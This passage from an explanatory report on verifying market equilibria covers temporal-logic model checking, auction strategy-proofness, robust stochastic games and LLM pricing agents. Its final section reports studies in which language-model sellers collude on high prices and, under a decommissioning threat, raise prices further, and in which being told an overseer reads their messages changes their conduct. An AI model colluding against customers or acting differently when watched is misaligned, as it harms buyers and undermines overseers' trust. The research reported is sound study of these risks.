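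The market has only a 1/4 chance of still being open after two months. If it is, a seller can expect at most 8 a month for an average of two more months, or 16 in total, and can guarantee itself 3 a month, or 6 in total. Its choice today can therefore change its expected later profit by at most (16 − 6)/4 = 2.5. This is less than the 3 it loses by charging the high price, so neither seller charges that price in any equilibrium, even if their strategies use memory or randomisation. The argument fails when sellers can change prices every month, because a high price then costs only 2 and can add up to 5 to later profit.

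The rule works only because this market is short-lived. If the market continued with probability 0.9 each month, it would survive two months with probability 0.81, well above the 0.4 needed to sustain high prices, so the old equilibrium would return. The rule would also delay honest price cuts.

### How EVE looks for a counterexample

Few sets of rules allow such a short proof. Gutierrez and colleagues built the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), a tool that searches for equilibria automatically. The user describes the agents in a modelling language, gives each one a goal and states a property. EVE then determines whether an equilibrium exists and whether the property holds in some equilibrium or in every one.

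Goals and properties are formulas in linear temporal logic, which describes a single endless run of the system with words such as "always" and "eventually". For example, "always eventually (A charges high and B charges high)" means that both sellers charge the high price at the same time infinitely often. Each formula is either true or false of a run, so an agent can't partly achieve its goal.

An agent that achieves its goal has no reason to change its strategy, so the search only has to deal with the agents that fail. In outline, it goes like this:

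1. Choose which agents achieve their goals.
2. For each of the others, find the "punishing" states, from which everyone else together can keep that agent from its goal.
3. Discard every step at which a failing agent could reach a state outside its punishing set by changing its own action.
4. Look in what remains for an endless run that has the property and in which the chosen agents achieve their goals.

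If the search succeeds for any choice in the first step, it has found an equilibrium with the property. Each agent follows the run, and if one leaves it, the others punish that agent.

The second step sets one agent against all the others, and EVE treats it as a parity game. In a parity game, two players move along a graph forever. Every state has a number, and the first player wins if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. Suppose seller A's goal is to keep making sales forever. States in which A has just made a sale get the number 0, and all others get 1. The smallest recurring number is then 0 exactly when A achieves its goal. More complicated goals need more numbers, and extra states to track progress.

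The extra states make the method slow. The number of states in the parity game can grow doubly exponentially, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input of size *n*. That is about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. No method can avoid doubly exponential time in general, because the problem is complete for the class of problems that can be solved in doubly exponential time.

### Sellers who maximise average profit

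Yes-or-no goals poorly describe a seller who wants as much profit as possible. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) also covers players who maximise their long-run average payoff. For these players, deciding whether some equilibrium, or every equilibrium, satisfies a temporal-logic property is PSPACE-complete, which is much easier than when players have temporal-logic goals. If the property has the simpler form "if these things keep happening, then those things keep happening", deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies it is NP-complete.

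One month of undercutting doesn't affect a seller's long-run average profit, and a rival who always charges low can hold that average to 3. A repeating pattern of prices is therefore an equilibrium outcome exactly when each seller averages at least 3. If both sellers always charge high, each averages 6, so this is an equilibrium outcome. Allowing price changes only every second month would make no difference.

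Suppose the authority instead fines each seller 4 in every month in which both charge high. Constant high prices now bring each seller 2 a month, less than the 3 from always charging low. But the sellers can take turns charging high while the other charges low, so that each earns 1 and 8 in alternate months, an average of 4.5. A check of every equilibrium would cover this pattern, but also one in which both charge high in three months out of five and take turns in the other two. Each seller then averages (3 × 2 + 1 + 8)/5 = 3, no more than by always charging low. A claim about every equilibrium can therefore fail because of one that no sensible seller would choose.

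These methods also assume that the market is deterministic. In both papers by Gutierrez and colleagues, the players' actions fully determine the next state, and the players use pure strategies. Rajasekaran and Vardi describe a strong preference for deterministic systems and behaviour throughout this field. The methods therefore don't cover a market that a third firm may enter by chance. Once chance is allowed, the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it for every game. It is undecidable even without chance when there are more than two players and they have private information.

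Considering only pure strategies can also make a claim about every equilibrium true simply because no equilibrium exists. Suppose one seller wants to match its rival's next price and the rival wants to avoid a match. Whatever pure strategies they choose, one of them would do better by switching, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. "Every equilibrium keeps prices low" and "every equilibrium keeps prices high" are then both true. EVE users should therefore first check that an equilibrium exists. Brice and colleagues propose a stricter test for such cases, which considers the responses closest to an equilibrium.

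For games in which players discount future profits, there is a program that will eventually confirm that every equilibrium meets a given payoff requirement, if this is true. If it isn't, the program may run forever.

### Auctions in which honesty pays

The designer of an auction can sometimes avoid the problem of multiple equilibria by making one strategy best whatever the others do. In a Vickrey auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 10, 8 and 5, the first bidder wins and pays 8. A bidder can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to it, a property called strategy-proofness. If it bids less, it may lose the item, and it pays the same price if it still wins. Bidding more can only help it win when the price is above what the item is worth to it.

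Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos (2008), in *Abstractions for Model-Checking Game-theoretic Properties of Auctions*, used the model checker SPIN to check whether a bidder could earn more by bidding dishonestly than by bidding honestly. They had in mind a software agent that arrives at an unfamiliar auction site, downloads the rules and has to work out how to bid. They published a longer paper, *Abstracting and verifying strategy-proofness for auction mechanisms*, in 2009.

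With bids from 0 to 1,000, the check took 1.2 seconds for 100 bidders and 8.3 seconds for 600. With 700 bidders, the computer ran out of memory. The successful runs were probably not full searches, although Tadjouddine and colleagues describe them that way. Six hundred bidders can combine their bids in about 10¹⁸⁰⁰ ways, and no computer can go through these one by one in eight seconds. The researchers also ran SPIN in a mode that saves memory by storing states in compressed form, which can cause it to skip some states.

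The second method is more convincing. For a bidder who values the item at *v*, all that matters about each rival bid is whether it is above, equal to or below *v*. However many rivals there are, their bids include one, two or all three of these types, which gives seven combinations. The bidder's own bid can also be above, equal to or below *v*, so there are 21 cases. SPIN checked them in about a third of a second, and the result holds for any number of bidders and any range of bids.

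The simplification loses information. For example, if the bidder and a rival both bid lower than *v*, the model doesn't determine who wins, so SPIN has to check both possibilities. Tadjouddine and colleagues had to prove by hand that any property that holds in the simplified model also holds in the real auction. But a violation that SPIN reports may come from the simplification rather than the auction.

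Strategy-proofness doesn't rule out bad equilibria. Suppose that in a second-price auction, bidder A values the item at 10 and bidder B at 8, but B bids 20 and A bids 0. B wins and pays nothing. A could win only by bidding more than 20, and would then pay 20 for something worth 10. Neither gains by changing its bid alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though the seller gets nothing and the item goes to the bidder who values it less. A rule-maker who worries about such outcomes still has to check every equilibrium, or rely on bidders to bid honestly because it is safe.

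### One market or every market

Most model checking covers one market of a fixed size, and a small change in size can reverse the result. Take the pricing game in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers, with very small price steps, and let it continue each month with probability δ. If *n* sellers share a top price of 1, each earns 1/*n* a month. A seller who undercuts gets almost 1 once and then, after permanent retaliation, almost nothing. The high price is stable if

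(1/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or *n* ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.7 the limit is 3.33, so at most three sellers can sustain the top price in this way. A regulator who checked the market only with four sellers would not learn whether the remaining three could sustain that price after two of them merged.

*Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions*, by Galimullin, Mittelmann and Perrussel (2025), has the same limitation. In a diffusion auction, a seller pays buyers to invite friends who will compete with them. Galimullin and colleagues devised a logic for describing how each round of invitations changes the network, the budgets and the sale. In one example, a seller has a budget of 5 and the best buyer within reach would pay 2, for a total of 7. The seller can spend its whole budget to get one buyer to invite a friend who would pay 9. This raises its total to 9 but leaves nothing for a second invitation,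 which would have reached the richest buyer.

A program can check in polynomial time whether a given set of invitations has a particular effect, including whether it forms a Nash equilibrium. Deciding whether the sellers have a suitable strategy is NP-complete. In both cases, the model contains every buyer's friends, budget and valuation, so the answer applies only to that network.

A finite check can sometimes be extended to a general theorem. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2018) describes how Tang and Lin did this for Arrow's theorem, which states that no rule for combining the rankings of several voters meets a short list of reasonable conditions. For two voters and three alternatives there are about 10²⁸ possible rules, and a program showed in less than a second that none of them meets the conditions. Tang and Lin then proved by hand that if a suitable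 rule existed for more voters or alternatives, one would also exist for this smallest case. No such step is possible for the pricing game, because high prices are stable with three sellers but not with four.

The other approach is to write a proof for all sizes and have a computer check every step. Kerber and colleagues did this for the Vickrey auction in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. The published proof they started from is one paragraph long and leaves half the argument to "symmetry". The Isabelle version has 404 lines because every step must be written out.

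Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, verified much harder cases. One is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which extends the Vickrey auction to many items and charges each winner the value that the others lose because it takes part. Another is a construction that turns any method of allocating goods into one in which no bidder can gain on average by lying, provided that the others are honest. They treated honesty as a comparison between two runs of the same program. The bidder reports its true value in the first run and may report anything in the second, and it must do at least as well in the first. Automatic solvers proved most of the resulting conditions, and people used other tools to prove the remaining few.

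The auction's designer has to do this work only once. Anyone who wants to take part can then run a proof checker without understanding the proof. Barthe and colleagues argue that this matters because many people don't believe that honesty is in their interest. In an Israeli system that matches psychology students with graduate programmes, honesty was the best strategy, yet nearly 20 per cent of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences. A certificate might not have persuaded them, since they would still have had to trust the checker. A software agent wouldn't have this problem if its owner programmed it to rely on checked proofs.

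A proof about an auction's rules doesn't cover mistakes in the software that runs it. Jouvelot and Gallego Arias (2022) address this in a framework for Coq, another proof program. They prove that several auctions reward honest bidding, and they relate an efficient version of an online advertising auction to its general definition, so that proofs about one apply to the other.

### An energy market that rewarded cheating

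Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, used model checking to find a fault in a published scheme for sharing electricity among neighbours. Each household has jobs to run, such as a load of washing. The cost of running a job for one time-step equals the number of jobs running at that moment, so doubling the number of jobs quadruples the total cost. The scheme is meant to spread the jobs out.

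At every step, a manager contacts one household at random. If the household has a new job, it starts the job when the cost is below an agreed limit, and otherwise starts it only with an agreed probability. The scheme's designers had shown by simulation that this greatly reduces peak demand and total cost, but every simulated household followed the rules.

Chen and colleagues modelled between two and seven households over three days, with 16 steps a day, jobs of up to four steps and a cost limit of 1.5. A household's benefit in each step is the number of jobs running divided by their cost. They let some households ignore the limit while the rest obeyed it, and used PRISM-games to compute the best expected benefit that the disobedient households could secure. With seven households, the model has 6.2 million states, and the whole computation took about 21 minutes. The model grows exponentially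 with the number of households, and eight were too many to compute.

A household acting alone, or with a few others, could secure more for each member than any larger group could. Chen and colleagues show the gains only in a chart, without figures, but the temptation follows from how the benefit is defined. A job that runs alone is worth 1 per step, and two jobs that run together are worth ½ each. A household that starts its job while a neighbour's is running therefore gains ½ immediately, and the neighbour loses ½. Both jobs would be worth 1 if the second waited until the first finished, but a household that waits can't be sure when the manager will contact it again.

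One additional rule fixes the problem by letting the manager cancel one job per step whenever the cost exceeds the limit. A household that keeps ignoring the limit then risks having its own job cancelled. When Chen and colleagues repeated the computation with this rule, households did best when all of them cooperated, and small groups could no longer secure more by breaking the rules.

Under this rule, households do not have to watch their neighbours or retaliate against them, because the manager punishes violations. The check covers only up to seven households, with one demand curve and one cost limit, and a real neighbourhood is larger. The deterrent could well be weaker in a larger group, because the manager cancels only one job per step, however many households break the rules.

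### Taking retaliation out of the learning rule

Punishment makes the rules work in the energy market, but between sellers it can keep prices high, so a regulator would want to remove it. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to do this by changing the market itself. For example, Banchio and Skrzypacz disrupted collusion in advertising auctions by switching from a first-price to a second-price rule. But such changes suit only particular markets, and some need a platform with the power to impose them. Sivachandran and Paleja instead propose changing how the sellers' programs learn.

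Their method, CURB, measures how much a seller's price depends on whether its rival has just undercut it. The measure is the total variation distance between the probability distributions of the seller's price after an undercut and at other times, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If a seller charges the lower of two prices with probability 0.6 after an undercut and 0.1 otherwise, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. The distance is 0 for a seller that ignores its rival and 1 for a seller that always charges the lower price after an undercut and never does otherwise. During training, the program's reward is its profit minus λ times this distance, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

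The main theorem concerns two sellers whose learning has settled on a simple penal code, an equilibrium with one agreed path of prices and one punishment for each seller. A seller's punishment begins as soon as that seller leaves the path. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that if λ is large enough, learning can settle only on codes without any punishment. The required λ can be very large. For the first pricing game at δ = 0.5 with permanent retaliation, their formula gives about 33, four times the largest monthly profit.

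The theorem doesn't show that prices will be competitive. Two programs could both learn to charge the monopoly price whatever happens, and the penalty would then be zero. This wouldn't be an equilibrium, since either program could gain by undercutting the other, but trained programs often miss such gains. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore add a second component, which regularly gives each program made-up experiences of undercutting a rival without retaliation, though they have no proof that this works.

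CURB reduced collusion in experiments that used the same market as Calvano and colleagues. The Collusion Index was 0.88 without intervention and 0.003 with CURB. Two rules under which a platform uses the sellers' prices to decide which seller customers see lowered it to 0.07 and 0.04, even though the sellers were tested without those rules. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly reduced it. CURB also worked with three sellers, with sellers who choose quantities instead of prices, and with neural networks.

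The theorem does little to explain these results, so the experiments are better evidence for CURB than the proof is. Sivachandran and Paleja used a λ of 0.2 or 0.5, but a rough calculation from their formula suggests that this market requires about 1. They also assume that colluding programs follow a penal code, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that hardly any pairs of trained sellers were in equilibrium.

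An authority would have to make CURB compulsory, because a seller has no reason to install software that removes most of its extra profit. It would also have to decide which reactions to penalise. In the experiments, any price below the recent median counts as undercutting. A seller that lowers its price because a rival has found a cheaper supplier is competing normally, but it would receive the same penalty as one that retaliates.

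## What if the model of the market is wrong?

A model checker needs exact probabilities, and nobody knows them for a real market. In our example, the third firm enters with probability 0.1 in each month of high prices. An estimate of this probability from ten years of such months would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.05. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 3,500 months, or nearly 290 years, and no market stays the same for that long.

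### How a small error can overturn an equilibrium

Suppose two sellers each choose between two technical standards, A and B. If both choose B, one large customer buys from seller 1 with probability *r*, in which case seller 1 earns a profit of 20. Otherwise the customer buys from seller 2, who earns a profit of 10. The payoffs are ten times those in an example from *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026).

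| | Seller 2 chooses A | Seller 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 chooses A** | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Seller 1 chooses B** | 2, 7 | 20*r*, 10(1 − *r*) |

If *r* is 0.28, "both B" pays seller 1 5.6 and seller 2 7.2. Switching to A would give seller 1 only 2 and seller 2 only 7, so neither switches and "both B" is an equilibrium. If *r* is 0.32, seller 2 expects 6.8 from "both B" and gains 0.2 by switching. "Both B" stops being an equilibrium once *r* passes 0.3, and an analyst who had seen 50 such customers choose could not tell 0.28 from 0.32.

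The damage is limited if the analyst accepts an approximate equilibrium, because seller 2 gains little just above 0.3. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) proves a similar general result for errors in how players weigh the future against the present. For any ε, a finite two-player game has a single pair of strategies that is an ε-Nash equilibrium for all time preferences that are close enough together. The repeated pricing game behaves this way near its threshold of 0.4.

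Errors in the transition probabilities are harder to deal with. For two players with opposite goals and a long horizon, Neyman cites a proof by Solan that the value of the game changes only slightly when the probabilities do, as long as no new transitions become possible. But the proof allows a different strategy for each nearby game. An investor with estimated probabilities would want to know whether a single strategy is good enough for all of them, which is an open problem.

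### Nature as an adversary

In He and Parker's method, published in January 2026, the modeller gives a range for a probability instead of a single number, such as 0.09 to 0.11 for the entry of the third firm. An additional player called nature then picks the probabilities within these ranges, separately for each state and each combination of actions, and always to do the most harm.

Nature's best choice is easy to compute. Suppose the next month can leave an investor in a state worth 10, 6 or 0, with probabilities in the intervals [0.3, 0.5], [0.2, 0.4] and [0.2, 0.4] respectively. Nature first gives every outcome its minimum probability, which uses up 0.7. Of the remaining 0.3, it adds 0.2 to the worst outcome, the most the interval allows, and 0.1 to the next worst. The investor then expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8, compared with 5.8 at the midpoints of the intervals.

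A guarantee must hold against the worst choices of both nature and the rivals, so the checker merges them into one opponent and has an ordinary two-player game again. In each round of value iteration, the checker first works out nature's choice for every cell of the matrix and then solves the matrix by linear programming as before.

He and Parker prove that it makes no difference whether nature chooses before or after the players. The robust guarantee therefore equals what an investor who knew the exact probabilities could secure in the worst game within the intervals. The guarantee also holds if the probabilities drift from month to month within their intervals.

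When two sellers each have their own goals, nature can't be treated as part of either one's opponent, so finding equilibria requires modelling it as a third player. In He and Parker's model, nature chooses probabilities that minimise the sum of the two sellers' payoffs. The checker finds the equilibria of the resulting game, but some of them hold only at the probabilities nature chose, so it has to filter those out.

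Suppose *r* lies between 0.2 and 0.4 in the game about standards. If both sellers choose B, their total is 10 + 10*r*, which is lowest at 0.2, so nature picks that value. The sellers then expect 4 and 8, and "both B" is an equilibrium. The filter computes how much each seller could gain by switching at any value in the interval. At 0.4, seller 2 expects 6 from B and would gain 1 by switching, so the checker discards "both B". It keeps "both A", where *r* has no effect.

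When *r* is 0.2, there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which seller 1 chooses B with probability 8/9 and seller 2 chooses B with probability 0.8. It fails too, because seller 2 is willing to mix only if A and B pay exactly the same, and they don't at any other value of *r*. Mixed equilibria will often fail an exact test for this reason.

An analyst can apply the same test to a proposed rule. Suppose the market in the repeated pricing game continues each month with a probability δ between 0.45 and 0.55. Permanent retaliation passes, since it works whenever δ is at least 0.4. Two months of low prices deter undercutting only if 3(δ + δ²) is at least 2, which requires δ to be at least about 0.457. This milder rule therefore fails, although a seller gains only 0.04 by undercutting once when δ is 0.45. The search itself would find neither rule, for the same reason that the ordinary search misses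 the high price.

### When no robust equilibrium exists

A robust equilibrium must be an equilibrium for every choice of probabilities within the intervals. It may not exist, even if each choice gives a game that has an equilibrium.

He and Parker give an example in which only one player's choice matters. In market terms, a seller can open a shop in the north or in the south, and the chance of success in each region lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Each possible game has an obvious equilibrium, which is to open in the better region, but no strategy is best in all of them. Choosing by coin toss comes closest. The seller's chance of success is then at most 0.1 lower than in the better region, so the coin toss is a robust ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.1.

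This definition seems too strict for many purposes. The absence of a robust equilibrium means only that somebody with better information might want to switch. The market may still be stable, because a seller who can't tell which region is better has no reason to switch. The result can also depend on an unimportant state, since the checker looks for an equilibrium in every state and stops if it finds one without an equilibrium. In He and Parker's experiments, the program reported that no robust equilibrium existed for two robots that each minimise the expected time to reach a goal.

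### What the intervals cost

He and Parker added the method to PRISM-games and reran older case studies, including the futures market with two investors. In most of these, they let each uncertain transition probability vary by up to 0.01 in either direction. The times in the table don't include the preliminary analysis.

| Query | Value, exact probabilities | Value, intervals | Seconds, exact | Seconds, intervals |
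|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for investor 1, 6 months | 4.58 | 4.46 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Guarantee for investor 1, 24 months | 4.85 | 4.70 | 261 | 437 |
| Guarantee for investor 1, 48 months | 4.85 | 4.70 | 2,181 | 2,264 |
| Equilibrium total for both investors, 3 months | 10.00 | 9.86 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Equilibrium total for both investors, 6 months | 10.25 | 10.19 | 5.1 | 224 |
| Equilibrium total for two robots, 12 steps | 0.49 | 0.40 | 5.1 | 2,882 |

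Investor 1 loses about 3 per cent of the guaranteed profit. That is more than one might expect from an error of 0.01, which on its own would lower the expected share value by two cents a month. The loss is probably larger because a month in this market has up to eight combined outcomes. If the probability of each can shift by 0.01, the chance of a rise can drop from 0.50 to 0.46, which lowers the expected share value by eight cents.

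Errors can also build up over time. The sum of the robots' probabilities of arriving within 12 steps without a collision falls by almost a fifth.

Robust guarantees take at most about twice as long to compute as ordinary ones, on models with over 2 million states. In the largest, a radio protocol, the robust computation was about 9 per cent faster because the values settled in fewer rounds. Robust equilibria can take much longer, since the checker has to solve extra models for each player to test each candidate. He and Parker completed models of up to about 0.4 million states within two hours, but the largest took 55 minutes instead of 3 seconds, and its players have no real choice in almost all of its states. For the futures market, they list robust equilibria only up to six months, whereas the ordinary method reached eighteen.

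An analyst can also let nature choose the probabilities that are best for the investor instead of the worst ones. The two runs give lower and upper limits on the value of the true game if the true probabilities lie within the intervals.

### Learning the probabilities from play

The intervals can come from observed play. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, September 2026) gives a method that estimates the probabilities from this data and determines when there is enough of it. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the user chooses a margin of error and a high probability, and the answer falls within that margin with that probability.

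The learner plays the game over and over, controlling both players. It steers play towards combinations of state and actions that it has rarely tried, and counts which states follow. After *n* tries of one combination in a game with |*S*| states, the estimated and true probabilities differ in total, summed over all next states, by at most

√( (2/*n*) × ln( (2^|*S*| − 2) / *f* ) ),

except with probability *f*. With four states and *f* = 0.05, this limit is about 0.11 after 1,000 tries and 0.011 after 100,000. A hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times more precise.

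The learner stops when the largest remaining error can no longer change any player's expected payoff by more than ε/4. It then solves the robust game that contains every set of probabilities still compatible with the data, and gives one of two answers:

- A pair of strategies that is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game. If the true game has an exact memoryless equilibrium, the players' total is also within ε of the best one.
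- A certificate that the true game has no exact memoryless equilibrium.

The certificate is reliable when the learner issues it, but the learner may not do so for every game without an exact equilibrium. It issued the certificate in all ten runs of one such game. In a version of the snowball game, which also has no exact equilibrium, it instead returned an approximate equilibrium in which the player hides with probability 0.999.

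Up to logarithmic factors, the number of plays the method needs is at most proportional to

*R*² × *H*⁴ × |*S*|² × |*A*| / (*p* × ε²),

where *R* is the largest reward in a round, *H* the number of rounds, and |*A*| the number of combinations of actions. *p* is a lower limit on the chance of reaching the least accessible combination when both players try to. Doubling the number of rounds multiplies the bound by 16. The experiments came close to this, with the number of plays growing as *H* to the power 3.94.

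Even tiny games need a lot of data. One with four states, four combinations of actions and three rounds took 5.9 million plays at ε = 0.2, and about 25 million at ε = 0.1. If sellers changed prices every 15 minutes, 5.9 million plays of three rounds would last about 500 years. Targeted exploration reduces the number of plays needed. In a game that requires several coordinated steps, the learner needed 43 million plays with targeted exploration, compared with 730 million for random play. But nobody could collect this much data from one real market, so the plays would have to come from a simulator, and the guarantee would then apply only to the simulator.

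Another obstacle is that exploring the market efficiently requires control of both players. Competing sellers would have to plan their prices together, so they would not really be competing. Learning by independent players is an open problem, according to He and Parker.

The solver is a less obvious weakness. The proof assumes a solver that finds the best robust equilibrium whenever one exists, but the experiments use PRISM-games, and they also treat its answers as the ground truth. Since PRISM-games misses the high price in the repeated pricing game, a learner with perfect data would still report low prices there.

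### Errors that intervals do not cover

Intervals allow for wrong probabilities only. Other mistakes can matter far more.

He and Parker require every probability interval either to be zero throughout or to stay above zero, so nature can't introduce an event that the modeller thought impossible. If the third firm enters with a probability of 0.001 a month instead of 0.002, it still enters eventually with probability 1, but if the probability is 0, it never enters. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) proves that values change continuously with the probabilities as long as the same transitions remain possible, but can jump otherwise, even when nobody has a choice to make. The learning method has the same limitation, because the user must specify in advance which transitions can occur.

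A model of a market can be wrong because it leaves out an action. In the market with 1,000 customers, letting the rival sell at cost cut a seller's guaranteed profit by three-quarters, whereas the probability intervals in the futures market cut guaranteed profit by 3 per cent. Adjusting the probabilities would not have revealed the larger loss, because the model did not include the lower price.

**Wrong payoffs.** Both of He and Parker's methods assume the rewards are known. Suppose customers in the 1,000-customer market react more strongly to price differences than the analyst thought, so that μ is 0.20 instead of 0.25. Undercutting then earns 365 instead of 333, and the δ needed to sustain the price of 1.75 rises from 0.16 to 0.30. If μ is 0.30, undercutting isn't profitable at all. An analyst can model some of these errors as uncertain probabilities, for example by making demand randomly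 strong or weak. But nature would then choose separately for each pair of prices, and could make customers sensitive at one pair and loyal at another. An error in μ shifts all the profits together, so it is better to repeat the whole calculation for several values of μ.

**Rivals outside the model.** A fourth seller can be enough to make the top price unsustainable. An analyst who overlooks that seller gets the wrong answer, and widening the intervals does not correct it.

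Customers may respond to an agent's strategy by learning to wait for promotions, and rivals may retrain their software after losing sales. A robust guarantee covers such changes if they only shift probabilities within the intervals. It doesn't cover a rival that starts to use a new price or customers who leave for good, unless the model already includes those possibilities. The learning method also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed while it collects data, but using the resulting strategy can change them. For example, an investor might estimate how often the shares rise and use this to decide when to reserve. If many others do the same and buy on the same day, their purchases move the price, and the old frequencies no longer apply.

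## Do the guarantees hold for agents built on language models?

An auditor can copy out a Q-learning seller's whole table and check every row, but a seller built on a language model has no such table. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) built sellers in which the model receives a text before every round with the prices from the last 100 rounds, the seller's own sales and profits, and the model's notes from the previous round. The model replies with new notes and a price. If two sellers had only 21 possible prices each, there would be about 10²⁶⁴ possible price histories over 100 rounds, and the notes can contain any text.

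An agent's reply also depends on things outside the market, such as the wording of the owner's instructions and the version of the model. Agents that can write to each other can make promises and threats, which are missing from a game where the only moves are prices.

### How these agents set prices

Fish and colleagues tested two GPT-4 sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used to test Q-learning, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. They ran 21 games of 300 rounds with each of two prompts. Both prompts instructed the sellers to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. The first added that sellers should not undermine profitability, and the second added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the second and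 were clearly higher with the first, where profits came close to the monopoly level.

The effect persisted with a newer model, though its size changed. In February 2026, sellers run by GPT-5.2 with the first prompt charged 1.79 on average, and their profits were about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

In the repeated pricing game, sellers who care too little about the future can't sustain high prices, so an owner might try to prevent collusion by telling an agent to be impatient. When Fish and colleagues told sellers with the second prompt that early profit is always better than late profit, the average price hardly changed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports a stronger response from DeepSeek-R1, whose prompts set the period over which to maximise profit. Prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 10 per cent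 above it with one patient and one short-sighted seller, and about equal to it with two short-sighted sellers. An analyst therefore can't assume that an agent has the discount factor written in its prompt.

A seller's notes also affect its prices. Fish and colleagues reset finished games to an early round and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller's next price rose by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These changes are small, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, but they show that two sellers with identical price histories can behave differently. An auditor who defines the state by prices alone therefore leaves out the notes, which affect the next price.

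*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026) studies a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Unit costs are 0.10 and nobody pays more than 0.36. When Gemini 3 Flash sellers saw every recent price, including the rival's, and set a new price each round, customers got 15 per cent of the gains from trade. Customers got 95 per cent when the sellers saw only a summary of their own sales and profits and chose a probability for each of 21 prices every 25 or 50 rounds.

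Further runs in the market that Fish and colleagues had used helped to explain the difference. Restricting the seller to 21 prices or asking it for probabilities left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the increase over the competitive price. The information given to the seller therefore seems to affect prices more than the form of its answer does.

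### How they trade in auctions

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid reaches an ask. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran one with five sellers, who valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers, who valued it at $100. With GPT-4.1 sellers, the average trade price was $90.52 when sellers could message each other and $87.71 when they could not. Sellers who could message each other posted higher asks but made less total profit over 30 rounds (451 against 613). Each condition had ten sessions, and the margins of error overlap for both price and profit.

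A message from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins had a larger effect, raising the average price to $96.26. Warning the sellers that an overseer was reading their messages lowered the price to $86.24 without the threat, but made almost no difference with it.

With five identical buyers, five identical sellers and one lot each, supply equals demand at any price from $80 to $100. Agrawal and colleagues treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. A price of $96 shows that sellers took most of the gain, but they could have done so by bargaining hard, without colluding. The sellers' written reasoning is better evidence of collusion, because a separate model that scored it detected more attempts to coordinate when sellers could send messages.

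*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving 11 buyers and 11 sellers different price limits, from $0.75 to $3.25. Supply then equals demand only at $2.00, with six trades. The design comes from a 1962 experiment by Vernon Smith, in which human traders came close to that result within five rounds. The table gives averages for the fifth round. Spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

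| Traders | Trades | Price ($) | Spread (%) | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 1.82 | 15.6 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 2.13 | 11.7 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 2.24 | 28.1 | 0.72 |
| Humans, 1962 | 6 | 2.03 | 3.5 | not given |

An analyst who solved this auction for its competitive equilibrium would have predicted six trades at $2.00 for all three models. But GPT-5.4 traders mostly improved their offers one cent at a time, and many rounds ended before bids and asks met. Struski and colleagues point out that this complicates accusations of collusion, because high prices and repeated one-cent cuts can come from agents that never find the competitive price.

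### Limiting the agent to a list of moves

A platform can accept only moves from a fixed list, such as 21 prices or the choice between reserving and waiting, and replace any other reply with a default move. Only the language model's final choice then reaches the market. The checker doesn't need a description of how the language model chooses, because a guarantee has to hold for all strategies of the other players. The guarantee therefore still holds if a rival's owner changes its prompt or language model halfway through.

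In the three-month futures market, investor 1 can therefore guarantee an expected $4.33 against a rival run by any language model. Messages between the rival and the market don't change this guarantee, because the computation already allows the two to share a plan.

This proof is about the rules, and it assumes that the platform enforces the list, that the game model has the right payoffs and probabilities, and that investor 1 follows the computed strategy. If investor 1 is itself a language model, its owner should leave the decision to that strategy and the coin toss to a random number generator. The $4.33 guarantee no longer applies if the language model reveals its choice early or if a rival persuades it through messages to follow a different plan.

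The guarantee can also hold but be useless. In a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, a rival can sell at cost, so the guaranteed profit is zero. Yet two sellers who both charge the maximum price of 0.36 earn 130 each per round.

### Do the agents play an equilibrium?

An equilibrium result is harder to apply, because it describes what happens if each agent plays a particular strategy. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, actual play was far from an obvious equilibrium. Two Gemini 3 Flash sellers could see each other's prices. One saw the full history and named a single price each round, while the other saw a summary and gave probabilities.

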